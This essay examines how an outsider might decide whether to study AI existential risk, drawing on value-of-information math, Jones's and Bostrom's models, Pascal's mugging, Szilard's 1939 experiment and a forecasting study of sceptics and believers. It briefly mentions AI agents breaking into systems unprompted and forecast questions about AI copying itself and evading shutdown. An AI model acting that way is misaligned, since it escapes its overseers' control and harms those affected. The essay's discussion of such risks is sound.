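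Lewis's rule has a different problem, since a modest person still has to decide whose views to adopt. Averaging the tournament's two medians gives about 1.7% for extinction by 2100. The 2023 survey's median was 5%, but its question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline. An outsider who follows Lewis could reasonably hold either figure, or something in between. An outsider who defended one in a million, or 90%, would have to claim to see something most of these people have missed.

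## When is further thinking worth an unconvinced person's time?

An outsider who takes a probability from other people's forecasts, say between 1.7% and 5%, can stop there or keep studying the arguments. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that seems to favour further study. He proved that if looking at evidence takes no time, effort or money, you can expect to do at least as well by looking at it before you decide as by deciding without it.

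The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an experiment could have several results, and write U(a|e) for the expected utility of action a once you know that the result was e. Good's theorem is then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a|e)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,U(a|e)$$

On the left, you choose the best action after seeing the result, while on the right you choose one action and stick to it whatever the result. The left side can't be smaller, because you could always ignore the result and take that same action. Frank Ramsey proved this before Good did, in a note published only in 1990, sixty years after his death, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a neglected 1931 paper.

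*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, because the proof relies on several assumptions. One is that looking at the evidence doesn't change the outcome. This can fail when a patient reads about a tablet's side effects and worries until he has them. Another is that you have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, who include most outsiders. Suppose someone can only say that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and their threshold for acting is 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move the range to between 1% and 53%, which still includes the threshold.

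The biggest problem is that the theorem assumes learning more is free. Reading about AI risk takes evenings that people could spend on something else, and the theorem allows the benefit to be zero.

### A worked example

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before you decide, compared with deciding now. Suppose that a £1,000 donation to reduce AI risk does £20,000 worth of good if the risk is real and none if it isn't. Donating is worthwhile if your credence that the risk is real is above 5%, because 5% of £20,000 is £1,000.

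Before deciding, you could look into the arguments. Suppose you would have a 50% chance of finding them convincing if the risk is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. Finding them convincing would then multiply your odds that the risk is real by 10, and finding them unconvincing would roughly halve those odds.

| Credence before | If convincing | If unconvincing | Value of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
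| 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 34% | 2.7% | 0.43 |
| 6% | 39% | 3.3% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 71% | 12% | 0 |

The person at 1% wouldn't act without the inquiry. The inquiry has a 5.45% chance of convincing them, which would raise their probability to about 9%, where acting is worth 0.83 on average. The inquiry is therefore worth about 0.045 (5.45% × 0.83), or £45 if the unit is £1,000, which might justify an evening's reading.

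The person at 6% would act without inquiring first, for an expected gain of 0.2. If they inquire first, they'll act only if convinced, which raises their expected gain to 0.52. The inquiry is therefore worth 0.32, or about £320, mainly because it will probably save them from making a donation they would regret. The inquiry is worth nothing to the person at 20%, because they would act even if it left them unconvinced.

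With these figures, inquiry has some value for people whose probability is between about 0.5% and 9%, and is most valuable at 5%. Outside that range, nothing people could learn from it would change what they do. If the likelihood ratio were only 3, the person at 1% would rise to no more than 3%, so they would have no reason to inquire either.

Readers who overrate their own judgement can even end up worse off by reading. Suppose someone has an even chance of being convinced whether or not the risk is real, but thinks they are 10 times as likely to be convinced if it is real (a likelihood ratio of 10). If they start out giving the risk a 1% probability, they have a 50% chance of making a donation that is worth −0.8 on average. Reading therefore leaves them 0.4 worse off on average, even if they enjoyed the book and got it for free.

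Very high stakes are mainly a reason to act, although believers sometimes say they justify years of study. If acting yields 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold for acting drops to 0.05%. The people at 1%, 6% and 20% should then all act without further study, since they would remain well above the threshold even if they found the arguments unconvincing.

When a person is considering only one action, further thinking is worth at most the time and money the action would take. If they would act anyway, thinking can at best save them that time and money. If they wouldn't, the most they can expect to gain is the action's expected benefit, which they must value less than the time and money, or they would already be acting. Years of study therefore make sense for a decision that would take up years, such as a change of career, or for a government deciding how to spend billions. A person whose only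 options are a small donation and a vote could reasonably stop after a few evenings.

You may have read enough to make one decision but not another. If you put the risk at 20%, you don't need more reading to decide on the donation. But if leaving your job would be worth it only above 30%, you might need to read a lot more before deciding to leave.

### May a confident person stop?

Confident people on both sides therefore lack a practical reason to keep studying the question. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a believer who puts it at 20% can each calculate, without any error in the arithmetic, that more study would waste their time. Neither is entitled to ignore evidence they come across anyway.

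In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a paradox that seems to justify ignoring evidence against what you know. If you know that something is true, you know that any evidence against it is misleading. You don't want to be misled, so you should resolve now to disregard any such evidence you meet later. Fantl's case for ignoring some arguments starts from similar reasoning. Gilbert Harman, who first published the paradox, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once you have seen the evidence, you may no longer know the original claim, and then you no longer know that the evidence is misleading.

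Neither person in the example claims to know anything of the kind. They choose not to look for evidence because they don't expect it to be useful. If they happen to read a newspaper report of an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 100, the sceptic's probability should still rise from 0.1% to about 9%. Having decided not to spend time on AI is no reason to ignore such a report.

### The circle

Anyone who uses this method to decide whether to study AI risk needs to estimate how much good acting would do if the risk is real, how likely they currently think the risk is, and how reliably they can tell good arguments from bad ones. People who disagree about AI risk disagree about all three. A sceptic who starts at one in a million will calculate that further study has zero value, but the calculation doesn't test whether that starting credence was sensible.

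Even if he allows for mistakes in his reasoning, the inquiry would still have no value for him, at least on the figures used earlier. Ord and colleagues' correction for such mistakes raised a credence of one in a million to about 0.05%, a tenth of what he would need.

Plato described an older version of the difficulty in his dialogue *Meno*. The argument is that you can't search for what you already know, because there is nothing to find, or for what you don't know, because you won't know what to look for. The usual answer is that people can know part of something. If you lose your keys, you still know what they look like and which rooms you've been in. Similarly, you can estimate the value of an inquiry before you know the result, as long as you know roughly how probable each result is. Forecasters have used this idea to measure how informative different questions about AI would be.

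That answers Meno, but people looking for keys usually agree on what keys look like. Two people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe will often also disagree about how likely each result of an inquiry is and what it would show. The circle still allows inquiry, but it means that telling someone to look into the question more, or that it isn't worth their time, is rarely neutral advice.

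### Counting only people now alive

Leaving out future generations makes the inputs less controversial. Believers often multiply the risk by the trillions of people who might otherwise live. An outsider may not want to rely on that number, and may not need to.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which US agencies value an average American's life when they make safety policy. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Not all of this should be spent, because the spending might not work. Jones therefore writes

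$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk. He takes 0.01 as a cautious figure for effectiveness, which means that spending 1% more would cut the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its size. With a risk of 1%, and remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8%. His full model gives 15.8% of national income a year for a decade on its baseline figures, and at least 1% in most of the cases he tries.

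Jones calls his rough figure for the effectiveness of safety spending plausible, but it is a weak input because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. He varies the figure widely and finds that spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and the spending does little. With his baseline figures, his equation favors some spending once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. An outsider who puts the risk at 1% and accepts those figures should already support some public spending on safety, and refining the 1% estimate wouldn't change that.

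The answer is very different if the question is whether to build superintelligence at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the probability of immediate universal death is x, launching raises life expectancy when

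$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. By contrast, the benevolent planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would accept AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%. Much of the gap probably comes from what people stand to gain. Most people would risk more for another thousand years of life than for a larger income.

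Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions may be compatible, since someone could want superintelligence and also want to spend heavily on making it safe. Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Both analyses leave out future generations. Including them would only increase the spending that Jones recommends, but Bostrom's case for launching may no longer hold, because he says that existential risk becomes a central concern once future people count.

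An outsider who puts the risk at 10% is above Jones's cut-off and below Bostrom's 97%, and would still be between the two if further study changed their estimate to 3% or 30%. They would learn more of practical use by asking whether they believe the 1,400-year figure, or how quickly safety research reduces the risk, since Bostrom's best waiting time depends on that rate.

### Reading in stages, or paying someone else

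An inquiry that isn't worth its full cost may still be worth starting. The person at 1% again has a £1,000 donation at stake. If the whole inquiry would cost them £60 of their time but is worth only £45, they shouldn't commit to all of it.

They could first take a quick look that costs £5. It has an 80% chance of seeming promising if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, and its errors are independent of those in the full inquiry. The chance that it will seem promising is about 21%. If it does, their credence rises to nearly 4%, the full inquiry is worth about £320, and they should go on. Otherwise they stop, having lost £5. The expected net gain from this two-stage approach is about £49, compared with an expected loss of about £15 from committing to everything at once.

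Staged reading helps more people, but not everyone. A sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.1% would reach only 0.4% after a promising first look. That is too low for the second stage to be worth his time, so he has no reason to start. The method also fails if the first look is at a vivid story, which may seem promising whether or not it is true.

People can also share the cost of an inquiry. If a thousand people at 1% each value one at £45, they could together pay £45,000 for a much better inquiry than any of them would do alone. They then have to trust whoever does it, which brings back the problem of choosing an expert. They can reduce that problem by agreeing on what the investigator will examine, and which findings would change their decision, before anyone knows whose side the findings will favour.

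A group can have a reason to inquire even when none of its members does. For example, a sceptic at 0.1% and a believer at 12% may have to make one decision together, as the citizens of a country do. Both credences are outside the range in which inquiry is worthwhile for an individual. One possible compromise is to average them, which gives about 6%, where the same inquiry is worth 0.32. At 6% they would act, so the sceptic has a strong interest in an inquiry that might stop them, while the believer would prefer to act without it. If the group's default were to do nothing, these preferences would be reversed. This may be the most practical answer to confident people who see no point in continuing, because someone who is about to be outvoted has a reason to care what an inquiry would show the others.

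### Pascal's mugging

If huge stakes can justify attention to an unlikely claim, perhaps they can justify attention to any wild claim whose stated stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. He observed that the size of a promise can grow much faster than its complexity. A number in the trillions takes only a few symbols to write, and one too large to imagine takes only a few more. A person's disbelief may not grow fast enough to offset the larger promise.

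*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word. He values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives Pascal an expected return of 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

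A mugger could ask Pascal for an hour of his attention instead of his wallet, and by the same expected-value calculation Pascal would have to listen. Critics of the arguments for AI risk think believers are making this kind of offer.

The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* answers that the probabilities are far higher than the mugger's. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, never one in a sextillion. The author's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people deal with probabilities of that size all the time.

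That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole subject as a mugging, but a reader points out in a comment under the post that some critics are instead objecting to the claim that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than anything else because septillions of people might live in the future. The improbable part of that claim is the enormous future, and a high risk of extinction soon makes it even less probable.

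Counting only people now alive deals with both that objection and the mugger. If the most he can offer is to save all 8 billion of them, a one in 10 quadrillion chance that he delivers would save less than a millionth of a life in expectation. A 1% risk to the same 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An outsider can tell these two cases apart without solving Bostrom's puzzle. The cap doesn't fully solve it, since someone might have good reasons to care about vast numbers of future people.

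An individual's choice is still somewhat Pascalian, because it involves a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If the risk is 1% and your donation removes a billionth of it, there is a one in 100 billion chance that the donation will save the world. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses this kind of reasoning to ask for a pint of beer, relying on realistic estimates of the minute probability that everyday actions might affect humanity's future. But many people think it is worth voting in a national election, despite the tiny chance of deciding it, because the result affects millions of people. The comparison with voting works only if the donation lowers the risk. If an outsider can't tell whether a safety project would help or do harm, that is a better reason to keep the money than the low probability of saving the world.

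### Which ideas earn attention?

Yudkowsky has also given sceptics a reason not to start reading. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, he imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, since it could have been him. This is already unfair to Snodgrass, even though the detective hasn't accused him of anything, because once the police are thinking about one man, they will notice whatever fits him. If a witness later says the killer had brown hair, and Snodgrass has brown hair, they will think he did it, though many other people in the town have brown hair too.

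Yudkowsky uses bits of evidence to measure how much the detective skipped. Each bit halves the number of possibilities. If a diamond is in one of a billion boxes, it takes about 27 bits to get down to ten boxes, and just 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is needed to find out which possibilities deserve attention.

This explains why nobody is obliged to spend an hour thinking about the mugger's offer. Pascal has no more evidence for magic that rewards him for giving up his wallet than for magic that punishes him for it. A sceptic may say the same about AI takeover, and suggest that films and novels gave people the idea long before anyone had evidence for it.

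Fiction probably helped make the idea of an AI catastrophe familiar, but there is also evidence that singles out AI from other technologies. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that some people who develop AI say it might kill everyone, while people who develop batteries or malaria vaccines don't say that about their products. AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. Neither fact comes close to proving that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but both give some reason to consider the possibility.

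The arguments for AI existential risk support the broad hypothesis that people may lose control of very capable AI systems. They don't support a specific story in which a single system hides its plans and then releases a virus on everyone in the same hour. Someone who spends a week on that story has singled it out without most of the evidence needed to favor it over the alternatives. The same is true of someone who spends the week on one reassuring story, in which progress happens to stop just short of danger.

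### Ten per cent in 1939

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron. If they also released neutrons, these might split more atoms in a chain reaction, and somebody might build a bomb. Szilard had just given up on chain reactions. In December he had written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on them, because he couldn't find an element that would sustain one. The news of fission reached him without any effort on his part, and he changed his mind at once.

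In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking another physicist, Isidor Rabi, to tell Enrico Fermi that they should keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two men asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

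Szilard needed money for an experiment to find out who was right. His wealthy friends first wanted to know how sure he was that his idea would work, but he needed the experiment to find that out. A less wealthy friend lent him $2,000. He rented a gram of radium, got permission to use a laboratory at Columbia University for three months, and ran the experiment with Walter Zinn in one afternoon, on 3 March. That month's experiments showed that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

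Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for their book. Their lesson is that even a great expert's first intuition can be a poor guide to drastic change, and they ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for saying "Nuts!" They also say that a sufficiently remote possibility isn't worth thinking about.

Yudkowsky and Soares are a little hard on Fermi. By Szilard's account, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and was already setting up his own experiment. The outcome doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate either. An afternoon's experiment was worth doing at 10%, and would have been at 2% or 90%. Fermi and Szilard disagreed about secrecy, which was a much more burdensome precaution for scientists. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, and Szilard thought it was to assume the worst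 and prepare. Fermi won this argument at first, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that he lost it. The Columbia group published in 1939, after a French team had done so, and secrecy began only the following year.

People tell this story because Szilard was right, so it isn't evidence of how often such inquiries succeed. Szilard could also settle his question with an afternoon's experiment, and nobody has a comparable experiment for superintelligence.

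Even Szilard's clear result didn't bring in money for the next stage. An executive at a carbon company declined to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, saying he was a gambling man but couldn't gamble with the stockholders' money. In October a government committee promised $6,000, but the money didn't arrive until the spring of 1940. Szilard recalled that from the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States did a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

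## Do sceptics change their minds when they hear the arguments?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by people who disagree. It paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why and what would resolve the disagreement. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had hardly changed each other's minds, and critics suspected that they had never really engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the collaboration's results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, came out in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

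### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were believers, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers gave the sceptics a reading list that included a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median believer 31.

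Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems permanently controlled billions of people would not count.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
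|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Believers | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic's odds changed by a factor of 1.2 and the median believer's by a factor of 0.75. Even these small changes may owe little to the discussions. Six believers lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another had moved some probability to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the study's definition, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without talking to the other side, so nobody can say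 how much the discussions contributed.

### Could each side explain the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, starting with the critics' suspicion that the two sides didn't understand each other. At the end they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The believers wrote that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theory, which was much the same as what the sceptics had said themselves. The sceptics correctly reported that believers think alignment is technically difficult, progress is fast, and competition makes developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence against the critics' explanation.

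The researchers acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. A reader who commented on the institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the first item on the believers' list, the claim that survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This claim directly answers the sceptics' point that extinction would require many steps. As with Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, a person's estimate can depend heavily on whether they have in mind the steps needed for extinction or those needed for survival. The sceptics may therefore have understood the parts of the believers' case but missed the reply to their own main argument.

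### How the study scored a crux

The two sides may have disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years. To test this, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-term risk if it happened.

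The study calls its score for a crux "value of information", but it measures something different from the value of information in a decision. It measures how far the answer can be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty, whether or not they would do anything differently. The uncertainty of someone with credence *p* is

$$H(p) = -p\log_{10} p-(1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$$

which is zero when they are certain and highest when *p* is 50%. If U is the existential catastrophe and C is the event in the crux, the score is

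$$H(P(U))-\big[P(C)\,H(P(U|C))+P(\text{not }C)\,H(P(U|\text{not }C))\big]$$

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.217 now and will be 0.213 on average once she knows which happened. The score is the difference, about 0.0045, or 2% of her present uncertainty, whereas learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of her uncertainty.

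A score of 2% was good for a believer. But if Alice were only deciding whether to make a donation that is worthwhile above 5%, she would donate whatever the answer was, so it would have no value to her.

For both groups, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median believer's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about superforecasters, and their own median would rise from 0.1% to 1% if, by 2030, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

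The median person in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them, or if AI wrote several of the most popular phone apps, even though all three are popular talking points.

The participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The believers' median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Despite this large gap, seeing such growth might not resolve their disagreement about AI risk, because participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

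### Why a good crux would close only 5% of the gap

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a believer. The study works through one typical pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

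| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (believer) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake now differ by 22.7 percentage points. If testers find the abilities, the gap will widen to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If testers don't find them, the gap will narrow to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, which makes the expected gap a little under 22 points, about one point less than today. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the expected reduction is 5.35%.

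The figure is small partly because of a rule of probability. Your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you expect new evidence to raise your credence on balance, you should raise it now. A consistent sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that one piece of news will take them to 1%. Similarly, a consistent believer can't expect new evidence to lower their credence on balance.

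The expected gap shrinks only if Blake and Yael disagree about what testers will find. It stays at 22.7 points using Yael's forecast of 31.5%, but shrinks by nearly two points using Blake's forecast of 15%, because he thinks the result that would reassure Yael is more likely than she does.

Sceptics could still change their minds a lot. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance, so it has little effect on the average. Several surprises together might have a larger effect than any single one, but the study didn't include questions about combinations.

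### Near-agreement over a thousand years

Both sceptics and believers expected AI to keep advancing. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of cognitive work by 2100 was 90%, and the believers' was 88%. The study also covered a wider range of severe outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

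| Median probability | Sceptics | Believers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the severe outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of them in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, but on a different question from the one that divided them. For the period to 2100, the believers' estimate for catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics', but less than 5 times when less extreme outcomes are included. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from asking about milder disasters. It also comes from the sceptics' 20% estimate for the years 2200 to 3023, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

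The groups disagreed most about whether AI itself would wipe people out. The median sceptic put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, and the median believer put it at 12%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%. The median believer expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people for a long time, that AI would be slow to master physical work, and that society might choose not to use powerful systems widely.

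Calling some of these people "sceptics" may be misleading. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation was that the groups had different views of the world that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the believers started from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. These are two of the reference classes that lead to such different priors.

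The believers also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. Such a solution would lower the median believer's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. However, the believers would have chosen the people judging the solution, so the sceptics may have doubted the judges as much as the theory.

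Readers of the institute's summary argued about whose fault this was. One said that the difference might be special pleading unless believers also trust such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whereas sceptics can simply point to history. A third accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade clever people with good forecasting records strongly suggests this one is not good enough. That conclusion is reasonable if it is about how persuasive the argument is, but the failure to persuade is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years.

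Different values don't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to collect the arguments about existential risk, jobs and human relationships that prominent optimists and pessimists had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they disagreed mainly about cause and effect, what will happen, and what intelligence and control are, rather than about morality. The analysis covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. Still, it fits with the sceptics who regarded a 1% risk as far too high. If people on both sides want to avoid the same disaster, evidence could in principle lead them to agree.

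### How much can 22 people show?

With eleven people in each group, one unusual person can shift a median, and the ranking of most of the questions could easily be due to chance. For most questions, participants spent only about ten minutes on their forecasts. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and its staff recommended many of the believers. Believers recruited through another funder might have had different cruxes. The organisers also looked for collaborative people, so we can learn little from the study about how the angriest people on either side would behave.

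The study is a better test of whether believers can persuade sceptics than of the reverse. Only the sceptics had the extra reading, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

All of this took place in 2023, when the best-known AI systems were chatbots. Many of the sceptics' doubts concerned abilities that no system had yet shown. Since then, people who want demonstrations rather than theory have had much more to look at, and a new group of sceptics might start with a different estimate of the risk.

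People are slow to change their minds on subjects other than AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI study did well by that loose standard, since 15 of its 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, though not by much.

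### Audiences that were less committed

People who haven't spent years on one side seem to move more easily. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed his case with Kestin for about 35. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range of probabilities afterwards, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Those who knew least beforehand moved most:

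| How much they already knew | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. The paper's headline figure, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, is less dramatic than it sounds, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

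You would expect this pattern if the arguments were good and the experts had already taken them into account, or if the arguments were poor and newcomers couldn't see their flaws. The two experts who became less worried don't show which explanation is right. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign that they were really updating their beliefs. But Nguyen's work on clarity suggests that a good speaker can make people feel surer whether or not the speaker is right.

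The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, comparing the hypothesis that the event tended to push people upwards with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move either way. The ratio is not evidence about whether Soares is right, though readers used to seeing such ratios as evidence for claims about AI could easily misread it that way.

He also co-wrote the paper. The audience answered the second survey right after hearing him, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody has reported what the audience thought months later. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect on opinion had faded by then.

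When both sides have an advocate, support for the claim that AI is an existential threat can fall. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and support fell by about three percentage points. The vote didn't measure how large people thought the threat was, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both have voted for the motion.

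Who presents the arguments, and in what style, may matter too. Field describes interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates discussed AI risk with around 100 AI experts. Machine-learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical texts by other machine-learning researchers. This doesn't show that they found those texts more convincing, but a researcher who stops reading a philosophical essay early hasn't rejected the arguments that come later in it.

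### Weak arguments, different priors or loyalty?

Capable sceptics changed their estimates by only a factor of 1.2 after 80 hours on the case for AI risk, but this is limited evidence against the case. They had already spent months on the subject in the 2022 tournament and had presumably allowed for much of what they heard, so the change shows how much the remaining material added rather than how strong the whole case is. If failing to persuade the other side shows that an argument is weak, the sceptics' arguments were weak too, since few of the believers who lowered their estimates gave an argument as the reason.

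Different priors explain more of the disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their credences and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. The assumption clearly doesn't hold here, since some people start from the slow pace of historical change and others from the extinction of mammals.

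But the two sides also disagreed about how much a piece of evidence should change their odds. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly change one side's view but not the other's. This difference can be reasonable, and researchers could partly test it by checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse on other subjects, as the institute has suggested.

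Loyalty might explain the importance that each group gave to its own experts. If your friends all believe something, giving it up can do you more harm than being wrong about the year 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that each group trusted its experts' judgement, and reasoned that if those experts changed their minds, they had probably learned something important. Both motives would produce the same answers on a questionnaire.

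Even beliefs that people hold for social or emotional reasons can respond to facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conspiracy theorists talked with an AI model that gave them evidence against their particular theory. The conversation substantially and durably weakened their belief, although many psychologists had thought such people almost impossible to persuade. The new study found that this also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. However, a conspiracy theory is usually about something that has already happened, so there are records to check, whereas the sceptics and believers had nothing comparable to show each other about superintelligence.

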